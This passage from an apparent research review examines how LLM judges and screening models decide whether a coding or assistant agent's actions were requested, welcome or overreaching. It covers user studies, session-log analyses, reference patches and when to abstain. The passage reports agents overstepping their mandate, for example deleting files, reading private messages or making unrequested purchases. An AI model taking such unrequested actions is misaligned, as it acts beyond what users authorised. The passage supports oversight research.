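| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
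| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already allowed or blocked the action, so the groups aren't fully comparable. Participants also had nothing real at stake. Still, people who saw the same description of an action often disagreed about whether to allow it.

The model that screened actions for the second group was given the task but not the participants' preferences. It escalated all seven overreaching actions and three required ones, including an airport ride. Measured against what the task required, its recall was 100% and its precision 70%, though on only 18 actions.

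A judge that gives one verdict per action cannot predict what each person would approve when people disagree about that action. In the first group, such a judge could have matched at most 168 of the 238 decisions about overreaching actions (71%), by giving the majority's answer for each action. The regression-test example has the same kind of limit, but these decisions are real.

People don't always stick to their stated preferences either. Before the simulation, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle examples of such actions. In the group that set its own rules, participants made 56 decisions about overreaching actions to which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved the action in 24 of those decisions.

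Yan scored what the task required separately from what each participant wanted, which matches the distinction between requested and welcome edits. A user's later approval of an action doesn't show that the original request covered it.

### Evidence from after the edit

A judge that sees how the user reacted can learn more about what the user meant than the agent could when it acted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for such reactions in 20,574 real coding sessions. They counted a misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A model first extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 (53.9%) that the conversation supported. Two human annotators checked a sample of 200 kept episodes and confirmed 93%.

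Of the episodes that the second pass rejected, 15% were criticisms of the agent for an unrequested action when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Some of those criticisms may still have been right, because the developer might have liked the extra work, overlooked it or quietly undone it, and the logs often don't show which. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a user wanted an edit, although a complaint is good evidence that they didn't.

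A user's complaint may contain information the agent lacked. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, counts a message as a correction if the user "provides missing information or redirects the approach". But the judge's prompt in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, doesn't count new information as pushback. If a user replies to the `parse_date` fix with "it should handle spaces too", a judge learns what the user wants but shouldn't conclude that the agent ignored the original request.

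### What a reference patch costs

A reference patch also gives a judge more information, but it shows only one acceptable solution. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an early example of the problem. In it, models from 2024 and 2025 reimplemented functions from 28 research-code tasks, and the judge saw the expected answer beside the model's code. The judge gave the same label as human annotators 62.5% of the time and directly contradicted them 9.5% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the annotators accepted the code and the judge did not.

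For GPT-4.1, the judge rated 2 of the 28 functions completely correct. The annotators accepted 9, and 12 passed the tests. The researchers suggest that the judge rated functions by their similarity to the expected answer and so missed correct alternatives. They also found the annotators somewhat generous towards plausible but unfamiliar code, so some of the judge's rejections may have been right.

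Kumar and colleagues found that the effect of giving a judge a reference answer depends on how many answers are acceptable. A judge of news summaries wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw the article alone, and 70% when it also saw a correct reference summary. On questions with a single correct answer, adding the reference improved balanced accuracy by 0.05.

Code edits are usually closer to the news summaries, so the prompt should tell the judge that the reference is one of several possible solutions. No study seems to have tested whether this is enough. Test results are less likely to count against an alternative solution, but they show which edits are needed rather than which ones the user requested.

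### When to answer "cannot tell"

A judge should answer "cannot tell" when reasonable readings of the request lead to different labels and nothing it can see favours one of them. The debug log in the `parse_date` patch is unrequested under any reading. The type guard would be harder to label if the user had asked the agent to "make `parse_date` more robust", because that request might or might not include a guard.

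Models have difficulty with this kind of reasoning. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can tell when incomplete medical information is enough for a conclusion, which means checking that the conclusion holds whatever the missing facts are. The models sometimes abstained when they had enough information, but more often they drew a conclusion when they didn't.

How sure a judge should be depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong label costs 1 and an abstention costs c, a judge whose best label has probability p should answer only when

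p > 1 − c

In the regression-test example, p is 0.6. If asking the user is a fifth as bad as a wrong label, the threshold is 0.8 and the judge should abstain. If asking is half as bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the judge should answer.

A probability is more useful than a yes or no for estimating a rate. If 60 of 100 users who send the same request want a test, a judge that outputs 0.6 each time gives the right total without identifying which users want one.

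Both uses need reliable probabilities, and judges often don't provide them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests a cheap judge that passes uncertain cases to a stronger one, found that when judging prose without a reference answer, every judge was confident but close to chance. Kikuta tested whether models could tell which predictions of users' requests were likely to be right. Three existing models scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on average, where 0.5 is chance, and a model trained for the purpose reached 0.69. Showing only the predictions that the trained model rated highest raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 47% to 62%, but also discarded 63% of the correct sets of predictions.

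Some judges have no "cannot tell" label. Ji and colleagues used a language model to sort runs in which the agent took no action into asking, refusing and deferring. A human annotator marked 7 of 100 such cases as unclear, and the model had labelled all seven as deferring. The reported kappa of 0.86 excludes these cases. Tang and colleagues gave their judge a "cannot determine" label for the causes of misalignment, which it used for 26.85% of episodes.

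The right step after a judge abstains depends on why it abstained. Passing the case to a stronger judge helps if the first one misread the request, but not if the request is ambiguous. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that an uncertain judge first look for more evidence, then flag the case for a person if it is still unsure. If the agent added a regression test, for example, the judge could search the repository for a rule that every fix needs a test. If there is no such rule and the request remains ambiguous, only the user can settle what they meant. The question should then be "Did you mean to include this?" rather than "May I keep this?", because people often approve actions they never asked for.
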